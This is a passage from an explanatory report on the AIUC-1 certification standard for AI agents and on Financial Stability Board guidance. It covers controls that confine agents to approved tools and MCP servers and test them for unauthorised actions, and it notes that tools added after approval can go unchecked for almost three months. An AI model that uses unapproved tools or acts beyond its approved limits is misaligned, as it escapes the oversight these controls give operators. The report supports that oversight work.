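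### AIUC-1, an audit scheme for agents

AIUC launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard covers particular agents, so it is more relevant here than a general certificate. Accredited auditors examine the company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue a certificate. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the auditor assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

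In the July 2026 release, control B006 recommends restricting an agent to approved services and MCP servers, with alerts when it tries to go beyond them. D003 recommends limiting tool calls to approved functions and checking their inputs. D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, including whether the agent can take unauthorised actions.

The standard is weaker on tools that change after approval, because it makes "monitoring MCP tool definitions for unauthorized changes after initial approval" optional. E004 requires companies to document which changes need formal review. Its examples include a new model, altered guardrails and a 10% change in test performance, but not a new tool. C002 requires testing before deployment only for changes that need formal review. A company could therefore leave new tools off its list, add one the day after a quarterly test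 and use it for almost three months before an outside expert examines it.

AIUC's advice to the financial regulators is stricter. It lists changes to tools, permissions, memory and delegation among those that should prompt a new assessment, and recommends reconsidering the original approval before an agent works outside its approved limits. A company seeking certification should copy that longer list into its E004 policy.

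Zeltser is also concerned about who controls the process. The standard does not define "agent", and the company seeking certification chooses which agent to include and which auditor to hire. AIUC writes the standard, performs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that companies qualify for by getting certified. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives them a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for harms their policies do not cover.

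A buyer can still use the certificate as evidence that somebody tested the agent. Zeltser advises asking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting results from the latest quarterly test. The buyer should also ask for the manifest version the auditor examined and a list of changes since then. If the agent has gained an outbound tool since the audit, the certificate is poor evidence about the agent the buyer would use.

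### Guidance from financial supervisors

Financial supervisors have begun to address the same problem. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' capabilities can change, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts".

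According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the guidance recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The guidance also replaced earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents do not reason like people.

According to AIUC, the Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), already called for new risk assessments after certain events, as well as version control and rollback where available. AIUC wanted the FSB to also define a material change, since a bank that sets its own definition could exclude a new tool.

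The FSB's decisions are not binding, so any obligation has to come from national authorities. A bank can still test its own triggers before a supervisor asks about them. It could give a copy of an agent a new payment tool and check that the gateway refuses every call to it until someone has repeated the risk assessment and approved the tool.
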